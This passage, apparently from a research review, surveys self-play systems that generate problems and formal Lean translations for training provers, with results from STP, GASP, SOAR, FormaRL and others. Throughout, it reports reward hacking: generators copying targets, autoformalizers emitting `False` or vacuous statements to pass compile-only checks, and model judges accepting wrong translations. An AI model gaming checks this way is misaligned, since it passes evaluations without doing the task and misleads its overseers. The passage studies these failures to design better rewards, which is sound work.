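| A, an inequality | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B, an inequality | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
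| C, about remainders | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Targets 1 and 4 are matched to A, and targets 2 and 3 to C. A and C each get a weight of 1/2, and B gets 0. STP multiplies the weights by the number of conjectures, so A, B and C end up with 1.5, 0 and 1.5. Inequalities made up two thirds of the batch but get half of the training weight. The average similarity between a target and its match is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.725. If the three conjectures had to keep equal weights, the best possible average would be 0.625.

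The case also shows two weaknesses. B gets no weight, even though it is almost as close to target 1 as A is. Nothing in the batch is really about counting, so target 4's weight goes to an inequality. Reweighting can't bring back a topic that has vanished, though it can restore one that has become rare.

In the version that Dong and Ma ran, once a conjecture's weight passes 3, further targets go to other conjectures, because very large weights could make training unstable. In the Lean run, they also gave statements from the validation sets of two benchmarks extra influence after the first 24 rounds, by counting each one towards its 128 nearest conjectures instead of one.

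Dong and Ma report no run without the reweighting, so its effect on the final result is unknown. They checked 20 targets by hand and found 13 unprovable, so many of the targets that set the weights are probably unprovable. Conjectures still gain weight by resembling a badly translated statement.

### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li treat diversity as a property of their graph of theorems. A theorem counts as provable if a prover succeeds on it with probability at least p. For any prover they consider, the success rates on two neighbouring theorems may differ by at most p/2. A prover that can prove one theorem therefore succeeds on each of its neighbours with probability at least p/2, which is enough to find a proof in a modest number of attempts.

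Their result that random moves between neighbours make the provable set grow exponentially depends on a connectivity condition. If we list all the neighbours of each theorem in any finite set, at least a fixed fraction 1/κ of the entries must lie outside the set, however large it is.

An infinite tree in which every theorem has three neighbours meets the condition with κ = 3. A flat grid does not, because the share of entries in the points' neighbour lists that lie outside a block falls as the block grows, from 10% for a block of 10 by 10 points to 1% for a block of 100 by 100.

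Let ε be the share of its training distribution on which the prover still falls short of p. Chen and Li prove that, with high probability, the number of provable theorems after t rounds is at least a constant times

((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ

The bound grows exponentially if ε is below 1/(2κ²). For the tree, ε must be under 5.6%. With ε = 1%, the guaranteed growth is about 10% per round, so the bound doubles every seven or eight rounds. With κ = 10, ε must be under 0.5%.

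An edge means only that two theorems are about equally hard, so the new theorems may all be variants of one exercise, as in Chen and Li's example from group theory. Each statement there has the form "some power of g equals h" for a given element h, and its proof is the exponent. Multiplying h by g gives a neighbouring statement whose exponent is one higher. A conjecturer could move from one to the next for a long time without a new idea. These statements form a cycle in the graph, which doesn't meet the connectivity condition, so the growth theorem doesn't apply to them.

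Chen and Li measure diversity by counting the theorems within a small number of steps, τ, of the provable set. They interpret these as the theorems that a prover could reduce to something it can already prove. If two provers each prove six theorems, but one prover's theorems are all in one cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second prover has more theorems within τ steps.

A conjecturer can't easily optimize that count, so they propose a substitute. Draw a theorem from the training distribution D and take τ random steps. Let q(x) be the probability of ending at x, and π(x) the share of time that an endless random walk spends there. The diversity of D is

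Div(D) = 1 ÷ Σ q(x)² / π(x)

Suppose there are twelve theorems in two clusters of six, and π(x) is 1/12 for each theorem. If the walks end evenly spread over one cluster, q(x) is 1/6 for its six theorems and the diversity is 1/2. If they end evenly spread over both clusters, the diversity is 1, the maximum. Chen and Li prove that a high score guarantees many theorems within τ steps if the prover has learned its training distribution well.

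Their improved conjecturer, described in the previous section, weights its neighbours to maximize this score. Neighbours in the same cluster lead to much the same theorems, so each gets little weight, and links to other clusters get more. Chen and Li analyse a family of graphs made of tightly connected clusters. If each cluster has 100 theorems and each theorem links to four other clusters, a simple random walk changes cluster in about 4% of steps, and the improved conjecturer does so in roughly 80%.

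The theory depends most on the assumption that a program can list any theorem's neighbours. Such a list could not contain false statements, because a prover that succeeds on a theorem must also succeed fairly often on its neighbours. The conjecturers in STP and SGS have no such list and often write false statements. Nobody has shown that the theorems expressible in Lean meet the connectivity condition either.

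The measure also detects crowding better than shallowness. Chen and Li note that under the connectivity condition, a larger provable set is always more diverse by their definition. A family of arithmetic exercises with enough branching variants could therefore score well. Their method helps most when the graph has poorly connected clusters and the conjecturer gets stuck in one of them.

### Apparent diversity in informal self-play

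Two 2026 papers tested how well simple measures of diversity continue to work during training. Both build on R-Zero, the self-play system for informal mathematics questions. R-Zero's repetition penalty lowers a question's reward if many others in the same batch share its word sequences.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty fell during training while the questions became more repetitive. The penalty doesn't cover questions from earlier rounds, so the writer can return to them. It also compares only wording. For example, a puzzle that gives the total heads and legs of some chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles, but both lead to the same pair of equations.

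To measure the repetition, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of the three closest earlier questions. The share of duplicates in R-Zero rose from 71% to 84%. Li and colleagues had told GPT-4o to count two questions as duplicates if they needed the same core technique, and to favour "duplicate" when unsure, so the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves.

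The remedy is to compare questions by how they are solved. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, leaving out the story and taking the numbers as inputs. The system embeds the program and penalizes the question if the embedding is too close to others in the batch or in a memory of earlier rounds. The share of duplicates then fell from 59% to 53%.

On mathematics benchmarks, R-Zero's four-billion-parameter model peaked at 49.1% but fell to 42.9% by the fifth round, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6%. R-Diverse, which penalizes questions that resemble earlier ones, reached 52.6%. It reached 49.9% without that penalty and 50.5% when it compared questions by their wording. Part of the gain comes from retraining the answering model on old questions, since the average was 51.2% without that step.

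Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that most of the collapse happened between the first and second rounds. The average share of answers that agreed with the majority rose from 50% to 86% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 71% to 92% for an eight-billion-parameter one. The questions had become too easy for R-Zero's difficulty target, which accepts agreement of up to 70%. Measures based on wording and on distance from earlier questions stayed flat throughout, so developers who watched only those measures would have missed the change.

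Dineen and colleagues restricted the writer's vocabulary instead of changing its reward. For each batch, they blocked a random 15% or 25% of the vocabulary, except for the tokens needed for formatting. This kept the writer from relying on stock phrases, because some of the words would be blocked in the next batch. By the last round, 17.6% of the larger model's questions were in the target range when 25% of the vocabulary was blocked, compared with 6.4% when none was.

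The answering model's benchmark average rose from 39.4% to 43.8% at the larger size. At the smaller size, blocking 25% lowered it from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%. Dineen and colleagues think that a small model has fewer ways to express the same thing and is less robust to missing words. The method would probably need care in Lean, where blocking a single symbol can make a whole class of statements impossible to write.

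The more varied questions did not come with correct answers more often. With or without blocked words, the share of questions that the writer answered correctly fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last. To separate the effect of variety from that of correctness, Dineen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini solve the larger model's final questions and kept only those where its answer matched the writer's. A fresh four-billion-parameter model then averaged 41.3% after training on the varied set and 38.2% after training on the ordinary one, so variety helped even when the answers were reliable.

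## Tying generated problems to target problems

A conjecture can pass every filter for triviality, novelty and diversity and still be useless for solving the target problems, as Bailey and colleagues found when they hid the targets from their conjecturer. To address this, developers have either given the problem generator a real problem and asked for a related one, or rewarded it according to how much the solver improves on real problems. Most of the experiments concern code or informal mathematics, where no proof checker is available.

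### Stepping stones towards unsolved problems

In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) took the first approach with programming problems. They built on Absolute Zero, in which one model writes and solves Python tasks, and added 146 "goalposts", real contest problems that the model could not solve. To find them, they started with 601 problems and removed any that the model solved even once in 100 attempts, before or during ordinary reinforcement learning on real problems. They also removed any that a model trained with Absolute Zero could solve.

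The model writes two tasks for each goalpost. It first reads the goalpost and writes an easier version, the "lemma". It then reads only the lemma and writes a harder version, the "lift". Jana and colleagues hide the goalpost in the second step so that the model raises the difficulty gradually and does not copy the goalpost's surface features. The solver makes ten attempts at each task, and the writer's reward depends on the pass rate s:

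lemma: (4s(1 − s))⁵ if 0.3 ≤ s ≤ 0.7

lift: 10s((1 − s)/0.9)⁹ if 0.1 ≤ s ≤ 0.5

A task outside its range gets −0.5. The first reward is highest at s = 1/2 and the second at s = 1/10. Neither formula includes the goalpost, so only the prompt ties the tasks to real problems, and an irrelevant lemma gets the same reward as a helpful one with the same pass rate.

GASP checks solutions automatically but not formally. The solver gets two input-output examples from a program and must reconstruct the program. The reconstruction passes if it gives the right output on three hidden inputs, so a wrong program can pass if it matches the original on those three.

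Jana and colleagues tested the trained models on 216 more recent contest problems. Within 20 attempts, GASP solved 33.7% of them, Absolute Zero 31.2%, and reinforcement learning on the real problems 33.1%. Combining GASP with the real problems gave 34.5%. GASP alone beat training on the real problems by about one problem. Jana and colleagues picked the best checkpoint from each of their runs by its score on these same problems, which probably inflates the scores a little.

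Over three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once, though a goalpost solved at one checkpoint was often unsolved at the next. The baselines solved none, but only because Jana and colleagues had chosen goalposts that the baselines did not solve. A comparison with two simpler versions of GASP, which wrote only one task per goalpost, is more informative. The version that aimed for a pass rate of 10% solved two goalposts, and the version that aimed for 30% solved 11, as many as the full method. Easier stepping stones therefore seem to help with the goalposts. The second writing step does not seem to, although it slightly improved the benchmark score.

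Some tasks led away from their goalposts. One goalpost is to count the ways to climb a staircase when each jump is twice as long as the last and the climber may not step down twice in a row. The lemma dropped both rules, so the climber can go up and down forever and there are infinitely many solutions. The lift then added a limit on the number of moves, which the goalpost does not have. Jana and colleagues report that models often reuse a problem's story instead of its underlying idea, and make tasks harder by adding constraints. They suggest a judge that checks whether each task leads towards its goalpost, much like the Guide in SGS.

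### A few human examples

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, use real problems more loosely. Their system, R-Few, builds on R-Zero by putting at most five human examples in the question writer's prompt. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 web questions. R-Few keeps R-Zero's reward for middling agreement among the solver's answers and its penalty for repetition. The paper also describes a term for similarity to the human questions, but its formula and algorithm leave it out. R-Few has no formal checker and takes the solver's most common answer as correct.

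With 5% of the human data and an eight-billion-parameter model, R-Few averaged 56.7% on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero and 56.0% for General-Reasoner, which was trained on the full collection. With a four-billion-parameter model, R-Few reached 50.7%, ahead of R-Zero's 48.2% but behind General-Reasoner's 54.3%.

R-Few's solver also trains on the human questions, with extra weight, so these gains may not come from the writer's prompt. Yu and colleagues don't report a run that trained the solver on the same 5% without generated questions, or one that used the human questions only in the prompt.

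The effect on the questions themselves is clearer. R-Zero's questions first became more repetitive, then contained a greater variety of word pairs, but mainly because they had become extremely long. R-Few's questions kept a steady length and variety under almost the same reward. Human examples can apparently discourage padding without a judge, at least for a while. But the conjecturer in SGS also received real targets, and it still degenerated late in training without the Guide. R-Few's solver trained for only 100 steps, which may be too few for the same drift to appear.

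### Rewarding measured improvement

Neither GASP nor R-Few measures whether a generated problem helped. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses that measurement as the reward. Its system, SOAR, starts with two copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model. One copy, the teacher, writes mathematics questions with answers, and the other, the student, trains on them. The targets are competition problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts. Half of them are used to compute the reward, and the other half are used for testing.

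1. The teacher writes four sets of 64 questions with answers. It never sees the targets.
2. Four copies of the student train briefly on each set.
3. Each copy attempts the same 64 randomly chosen targets.
4. Every question in a set gets the same reward, which is the average gain of the four copies:

   R = accuracy after training on the set − accuracy before

5. The next round starts again from the old student. However, if the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, one of the trained copies becomes the new student.

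Under this rule, a set of tautologies should earn no reward, because the student learns nothing from it. The same applies to questions that are hard only because they are long. The teacher is not rewarded for difficulty itself, so it can write easy questions if they help the student.

The table shows the share of test problems solved within 32 attempts. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems. Every row after the first includes training on the hard problems themselves.

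| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Plus questions from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Plus questions from SOAR | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Plus 128 real MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Plus the full MATH training set | 22.0% | 16.2% |

On MATH, SOAR's questions produced about three quarters of the gain that the full MATH training set did, and on HARP they produced half. The first row also shows that the untrained model solved some problems in 32 fresh attempts after 128 failed ones, so 128 failures do not prove that a model can't solve a problem.

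SOAR did better on average than the difficulty reward, which is 1 − s for questions the student sometimes solves. Results varied widely between runs, though, with standard deviations on MATH of 5.3 points for SOAR and 7.5 for the difficulty reward. Sundaram and colleagues trained only three teachers on difficulty, and one of them produced questions that brought little or no progress. The difficulty reward also narrowed the range of questions. Sets of 128 questions from those teachers contained an estimated 10.8 distinct ideas, compared with 28.3 for SOAR and 34.9 for the untrained model.

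SOAR has no formal checker, and the student trains on whatever answers the teacher supplies. A stronger model judged only 33% of the answers to SOAR's questions correct, compared with 55% for the teachers trained on difficulty. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that well-posed questions matter more than correct answers. But the stronger model judged about 64% of the questions well posed in both groups, so well-posedness cannot explain SOAR's advantage over the difficulty reward. Greater diversity is a more likely reason. Wrong answers would not be a problem in Lean, because a prover could train only on accepted proofs.

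### The cost of measuring usefulness

SOAR needs 16 short training runs for every update of the teacher, and the reward is still noisy. Suppose a trained student has a 3% chance of solving each of the 64 target problems. It will solve about two, with a standard deviation of 1.4 problems, or 2.1 percentage points. Averaging over four independent students halves this to about 1.1 points, as large as the gain needed to replace the student. Every question in a set also receives the same reward, whether or not it helped the student.

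A full SOAR run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end GPUs, or 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours for a small model. Sundaram and colleagues argue that direct training cannot match SOAR by using more compute. With four times as many attempts per problem, training on the hard problems alone reached only 12.4% on MATH. But an ordinary training run took about 100 GPU-hours, so the larger version probably used only about a quarter of SOAR's compute. The result suggests that extra attempts bring limited returns, but it does not compare the two methods at equal compute.

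Some systems estimate the improvement without training a student. *CompassPlay* uses gradients, which describe how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its error. Let g(x) be the gradient for a generated problem x with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient for the reference problems. A small training step of size η on x lowers the error on the reference problems by approximately

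η · ⟨g(x), g_ref⟩

where the brackets denote the inner product. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which removes the effect of their lengths. In coding self-play, 200 steps with this reward took 95 GPU-hours, while 20 steps of a reimplemented SOAR took 109 and ended with lower accuracy. The SOAR run was a single, short one, so the costs are more informative than the accuracies. In Lean, a version of the reward that also discourages copying matched the difficulty reward's final number of solved targets with 40% fewer GPU-hours, again in one run per method.

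*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar estimate for questions that a model writes from textbook passages. They point out that difficulty is a poor guide to usefulness when a question is hard because it is ambiguous or comes with a wrong answer. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) makes the same case for software repair, where many tasks are hard because they require specialist knowledge irrelevant to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues judged that full retraining for every update of the question writer would take too much compute. Their estimate covers only the next training step and is noisy, so they had to adapt the writer's training method to it. An eight-billion-parameter writer trained this way still produced better practice questions in mathematics and coding than an untrained writer four times its size. Their system has no formal checker either.

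A third option is to test generated problems in the model's prompt, which requires no retraining or gradients. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) breaks a hard problem into easier ones, adds them to the prompt with worked solutions, and checks whether the model solves the hard problem more often. A Lean version could give the prover a lemma with its proof and then ask it to prove the target. This would measure immediate help, so it could miss a lemma that teaches a technique that helps only after training.

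### Near-copies and the limits of fixed targets

A writer that can see the target and earns more for relevance can easily score well by copying the target, as happened in *CompassPlay*'s Lean experiments. Sundaram and colleagues also found in early experiments that a teacher given example questions often copied them, which is one reason SOAR's teacher sees none. GASP has the same partial protection against copying as SGS, since a copy of an unsolved goalpost would earn −0.5.

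*CompassPlay* counters copying by multiplying its reward by 1 − J, where

J = distinct tokens in both statements ÷ distinct tokens in either

An exact copy gets no reward, but a renamed copy may keep some. The earlier STP seed, which says that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, has 13 distinct tokens if each name or symbol counts as one token and the theorem's own name is left out. Renaming n, k and the hypothesis leaves ten unchanged, so J is 10/16 and the copy keeps 37.5% of its reward. A new conjecture only loosely related to the seed could easily earn less. In practice, the factor did suppress the copying.

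Hiding the targets from the teacher prevents it from copying them, but leaves the reward as its only source of information about them. Jana and colleagues object to SOAR on the grounds that if no student solves any target after training, every problem set receives zero reward and the teacher learns nothing. SOAR's targets were hard but not hopeless for its student. For a theorem far beyond the prover, developers would probably need a series of intermediate targets.

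Fixed targets also restrict what a system can discover. A lemma that opens up a new area of mathematics earns no reward if no target depends on it. The loop that rediscovered the theorem about α-open sets had no target, and a usefulness reward based on competition problems would not have rewarded it for exploring that area. AlphaProof ties its training most closely to a target when it trains on variants of a single hard problem.

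Sundaram and colleagues offer some evidence that the restriction is not too tight. Questions that SOAR generated for HARP also raised the share of hard problems solved in a third collection, OlympiadBench, from 6.9% to 12.0%, though these are still competition problems. Yu and colleagues sometimes leave all human examples out of the prompt so that the writer can explore freely. Jana and colleagues propose replacing goalposts as the model reaches them, but have not tested this.

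### Filtering the data or adjusting the reward

All these methods change the writer's prompt or reward, but Pu and colleagues argue that stability depends more on which problems enter the training data. Their experiments with and without a filter for valid programs, described earlier, also varied both rewards. The writer always earned 1 − s, with s calculated from either the program's true output or the output the writer had claimed. The solver earned its reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other answers. The table gives the final accuracy in Python, where the model started at 14%, and in their small artificial language, where it started at 53%.

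| Writer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | on | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | on | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | on | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | True output | off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | off | 0.2% | 38% |
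| Claimed output | Agreement | off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the filter mattered far more than the choice of reward. Without it, the writer produced programs whose output could change between runs, so even a solver rewarded for true outputs had nothing reliable to learn from. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, basing the writer's reward on true outputs sped up the collapse. Pu and colleagues think this is because clean, well-structured tasks help the solver's answers converge on the same mistake.

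However, the design gives the reward little chance to replace the filter. As printed, the formula for the writer's reward has no exception for tasks that the solver never solves, so an impossible task earns the maximum. Absolute Zero gives such tasks no reward. Pu and colleagues also did not test a reward for usefulness or a judge of quality. Letting 5% of invalid programs through from the start left accuracy at about 67%, but doing so only after step 150 reduced it to 42% at step 450. It is hard to see why starting later would do more harm, so single runs may vary considerably.

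A prover that learns only from proofs accepted by Lean should not collapse in this way. In the artificial language, solvers rewarded for true outputs did not collapse without the filter, and Pu and colleagues explain that the interpreter already filtered for validity. Lean's checker does the same for proofs. But the solvers did not clearly improve either, and valid data can still be useless, like the conjectures that SGS produced without targets. Pu and colleagues' filter tests only validity, so it is still an open question whether a conjecturer would do better with a filter for usefulness than with a reward for it. Their warning applies more directly to autoformalizers, whose mistranslations can pass Lean's checker.

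## Autoformalizers and rewards for faithfulness

An autoformalizer translates an informal source, so its output can misstate that source even if Lean accepts every line. If a program can tell whether the source and the output mean the same thing, developers can reward faithfulness as well as valid code or a proof.

### One theorem, four translations

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with a standard theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1. This is a faithful translation, with the name changed:

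```lean
theorem max_attained {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The hypothesis `hne` excludes the empty set, which the English sentence doesn't mention. One mistranslation in the paper leaves this hypothesis out. Another swaps the quantifiers, so that the conclusion becomes

```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
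```

This requires only that for every point y there is some point x with f(x) ≥ f(y), which is always true because x can equal y.

A translation can also contain a hypothesis that the original lacks. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a school problem asks for a proof that a certain sequence is arithmetic, and an existing autoformalizer added the hypothesis that the sequence is arithmetic. The same mistake in the theorem about maxima gives a fourth version.

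| Translation | Lean accepts the statement | Provable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful version | yes | yes, from a theorem in Mathlib | yes |
| Nonempty condition dropped | yes | no, false for the empty set | no |
| Quantifiers swapped | yes | yes, with x = y | no |
| Conclusion added as a hypothesis | yes | yes, by citing the hypothesis | no |

Lean can accept a statement before anyone proves it, because the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so all four versions get the same reward for compiling. If the reward is for being proved, the second version gets nothing, but the last two get the full reward because a prover will almost never fail on them. If the theorem were harder and the prover sometimes failed on the faithful version, the two weaker versions would get more reward than the faithful one.

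A reward for compiling also favours simple statements, because every library term is a chance to make a mistake. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4o translation that captured the meaning of a theorem in complex analysis but failed to compile because it used outdated names, such as `is_open` for `IsOpen`.

Pressure to compile can even lead an autoformalizer to change the meaning of a source that contains an error. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that formalizes students' proofs step by step. Experts judged its version unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but for 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and no statement that reproduced it would compile in Lean. The system kept revising the code until it compiled, which corrected the mistake, although it had been prompted to preserve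 the student's meaning.

Problems that ask for an answer allow another shortcut, which is to state only part of the answer. In *Conjecturing*, Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025) give the example of solving x² − 4x = 0, where a translation that says x = 0 is a solution has a valid proof but leaves out x = 4. They found that GPT-4.1 included the correct answer in 79% of its translations when they supplied it, but in only 27% when the model had to work it out.

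### FormaRL's two checks

Huang and colleagues reward a translation only if it passes two checks:

R = 1 if Lean accepts the statement and a model judge finds it consistent with the source, and 0 otherwise

For each problem, the autoformalizer writes four translations, and training makes it more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. Training needs only the text of 859 problems from two benchmarks, miniF2F and ProofNet, and no reference translations. The judge is DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model instructed to reject any translation whose conditions and conclusions differ from the source's. The system removes comments from the code before judging, so the autoformalizer can't influence the judge by pasting the source into a comment.

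A seven-billion-parameter coding model's single-attempt score on ProofNet rose from 4.0% to 26.2%. On uproof, a new collection of textbook problems that the model had not trained on, its score rose from 2.4% to 9.6%. The same model reached 7.5% on uproof after ordinary fine-tuning on 25,200 pairs of problems and translations. These scores come from a second, smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B.

Huang and colleagues then removed each check in turn, using a related model and testing it on ProofNet.

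| Checks in the reward | What the model learned to write | Lean accepts | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | text copied from the problem | 0.3% | 74.7% |
| Lean only | the same simple statement for every problem | 100% | 0% |
| Both | attempted translations | 35.6% | 57.1% |

Without the consistency check, the model gave its theorem a suitable name, `realPartConstantImpliesConstant`, but the statement was just `False`. Lean accepts this because a well-formed statement doesn't have to be true. Requiring a proof would have excluded `False`, but the model could then have written `True`.

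These examples translate the problem of showing that a holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. Huang and colleagues print a translation from the model trained with both checks. It is vacuous because its first hypothesis, that every set of complex numbers is open, is false. Its second hypothesis, meant to express that the imaginary part is constant, is true of every function. They don't report whether the judge accepted this translation.

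The problem is also false as stated. An open set can consist of two separate discs, and the function could be 0 on one and 1 on the other. A faithful translation therefore cannot be proved, so a provability reward would favour the vacuous translation, which has a short proof.

### How faithfulness checks work

A common check is to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language and compare it with the source. It missed the contradictory hypotheses about the Fresnel integrals. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used several models for this check and kept a statement only if all of them approved it, which reduced the share of surviving statements from 92.4% to 32.7%. After one more automatic filter, twelve experts at the level of mathematics olympiad medallists reviewed the remaining statements and rejected 28% of them. The review cost $6.89 per statement.

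A judge can also compare the Lean code with the source directly, as in FormaRL. Mathesis includes a more detailed version called LeanScorer. One model splits the problem into its premises and conclusions, and another rates the translation of each. One major inconsistency brings the score to zero, and minor ones lower it. Yu, Zhong and colleagues compared three checks, all using the same language model, on problems from China's university entrance exam.

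| Check | Share of accepted translations that were correct | Share of correct translations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdict by a judge | 73% | 100% |
| Back-translation and similarity | 93% | 50% |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% |

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, propose an even finer comparison that matches individual phrases with pieces of Lean code and labels each match. Their benchmark has 4,982 such matches in 460 items. The labels also depend on the source's conventions. For example, a textbook may assume throughout that all rings are commutative, and a judge given only one exercise would lack this information.

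If a trusted reference translation exists, Lean can check the new statement against it. A program tries to prove each statement from the other, and if both proofs succeed, the statements are equivalent. However, any two theorems are logically equivalent, so a strong enough prover given n = n could prove the theorem about maxima without using n = n at all. The check must therefore restrict the proof methods or require each proof to use the other statement.

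Restricting the methods makes the check miss some equivalent statements. Sivakumar and colleagues point this out for BEq+, a version based on a fixed set of Lean tactics. *StepFun-Formalizer* used a check from this family to track reinforcement learning. Over 450 training steps, the average share of translations judged equivalent to the reference rose from 25.8% to 30.3%.

References can also be wrong. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. *FaithformBench* (2026) avoids references by using reasoning steps that people have marked as valid, along with versions altered so that they should no longer hold. If a prover refutes the translation of a valid step or proves the translation of an altered one, the translation is probably unfaithful. Counting these cases gives a lower bound on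 how often an autoformalizer is unfaithful.

Developers can also train a judge, or critic, to check whether translations are faithful. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,000 translations labelled by experts, half of them wrong, and rewarded a model when its verdict matched the label. On a separate test, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way accepted 14.4% of wrong translations, down from 24.8%, but rejected 11.6% of correct ones, up from 4.0%.

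### How often the judges are wrong

Published error rates differ widely, even for the same judge. Huang and colleagues used a language model to introduce errors into correct statements and tested whether the judges detected them, as did Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*. CriticLeanBench, from Peng and colleagues, consists mainly of real autoformalizer output checked by people. ConsistencyCheck, from Chen and colleagues, has 859 expert-labelled pairs. Chen and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, which together imply the approximate rates for wrong translations in the table.

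| Judge | Test | Wrong translations accepted | Correct translations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | altered ProofNet statements | 6% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | altered ProofNet statements | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CriticLeanBench | 68% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | altered statements (Guo and colleagues) | 8% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, both must approve | altered statements (Guo and colleagues) | 6% | 40% |
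| QwQ-32B | CriticLeanBench | 21% | 6% |
| QwQ-32B | ConsistencyCheck | about 51% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CriticLeanBench | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a critic | CriticLeanBench | 14% | 12% |
| CriticLean-14B | ConsistencyCheck | about 34% | 13% |

The instructions to the judges also differ between tests, so the comparison is rough. But QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-7B both accepted far more wrong translations when the errors were not deliberate alterations. Genuine mistranslations are probably harder to spot, since autoformalizers tend to make natural-looking mistakes. Tests with artificial errors therefore seem to make judges look better than they are. The rejection rates on ProofNet may make them look worse, because Huang and colleagues counted every reference in that benchmark as correct, and some of the 23% that DeepSeek-V3 rejected may have been wrong.

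Some of these errors are oversights. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), two model judges both approved 17 translations of questions that have only one answer, even though Lean had accepted proofs of two different answers for each translation. When told about the two proofs, both judges rejected all 17.

A judge is also more likely to accept at least one wrong translation as it checks more of them. Qwen2.5-7B catches about 80% of wrong translations on ProofNet, so if its errors were independent, it would reject all of eight wrong translations only 16% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore judge only the first candidate that compiles, instead of using the judge to pick the best of several.

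Peng and colleagues use their critic this way to build a dataset of 286,000 statements, with up to 200 attempts per problem. In a sample of 500 problems, 12.6% had an approved translation after one attempt and 52.8% within 200. In a manual check of 50 olympiad-style problems, 38% of translations were correct after a single attempt, 54% after retries until Lean accepted the statement, and 84% after retries until the critic approved it too. Reviewers found lower accuracy in some parts of the full dataset, including 73% for problems from an online forum, which supply 70% of the statements.

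### Autoformalizers that revise their own translations

Two systems from October 2025 build the faithfulness check into the act of translating. ReForm's model writes a statement, criticizes it, and revises it until its critique finds nothing wrong, all in one continuous output. The final statement earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and CriticLean-14B finds it consistent with the source. Each critique also earns 1 if a larger model, Qwen3-235B, considers it accurate. Chen and colleagues combine these rewards by working backwards from the end:

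Gₜ = min(1, rₜ + γ · Gₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the reward for round t, Gₜ is the value that training assigns to that round, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Without the limit of 1, rewards for critiques would accumulate, and a model that translated badly and then criticized its work accurately for several rounds could earn more than one that translated correctly on the first attempt. Chen and colleagues introduced the limit to keep training stable, and removing it lowered the score on Putnam competition problems from 57.3% to 48.9%.

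The table shows the share of translations by the eight-billion-parameter version that Lean accepted and Qwen3-235B judged faithful.

| Version | miniF2F | ProofNet | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single translation, no revision | 82.7% | 59.1% | 40.8% |
| Revision, no reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 62.3% | 49.4% |
| Revision and reinforcement learning | 87.7% | 65.6% | 57.3% |

On Putnam problems, learning to revise and reinforcement learning each added about eight points. Both added less on the easier miniF2F.

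Guo and colleagues instead let the autoformalizer call two tools, the Lean compiler and the pair of judges that must both approve. They trained it by expert iteration on outputs that ended with approval from both tools, and then trained it to prefer outputs with fewer revisions. The same judges rated 65.4% of its translations on CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, as faithful, compared with 41.7% for a version that could call only the compiler.

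Revision became less effective with each attempt. The judges approved 69.5% of first attempts but only 8.8% of eighth attempts. When the system produced 16 complete translations per problem, the judges approved at least one for 96% of CombiBench. Human experts, however, considered only 49% of its single translations faithful, so some of the 96% is probably due to the judges having 16 chances per problem to approve an unfaithful translation.

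### Adding prover success to the reward

Mathesis is the clearest case of an autoformalizer trained on a prover's results. Its first training stage uses reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_sem + R_ver

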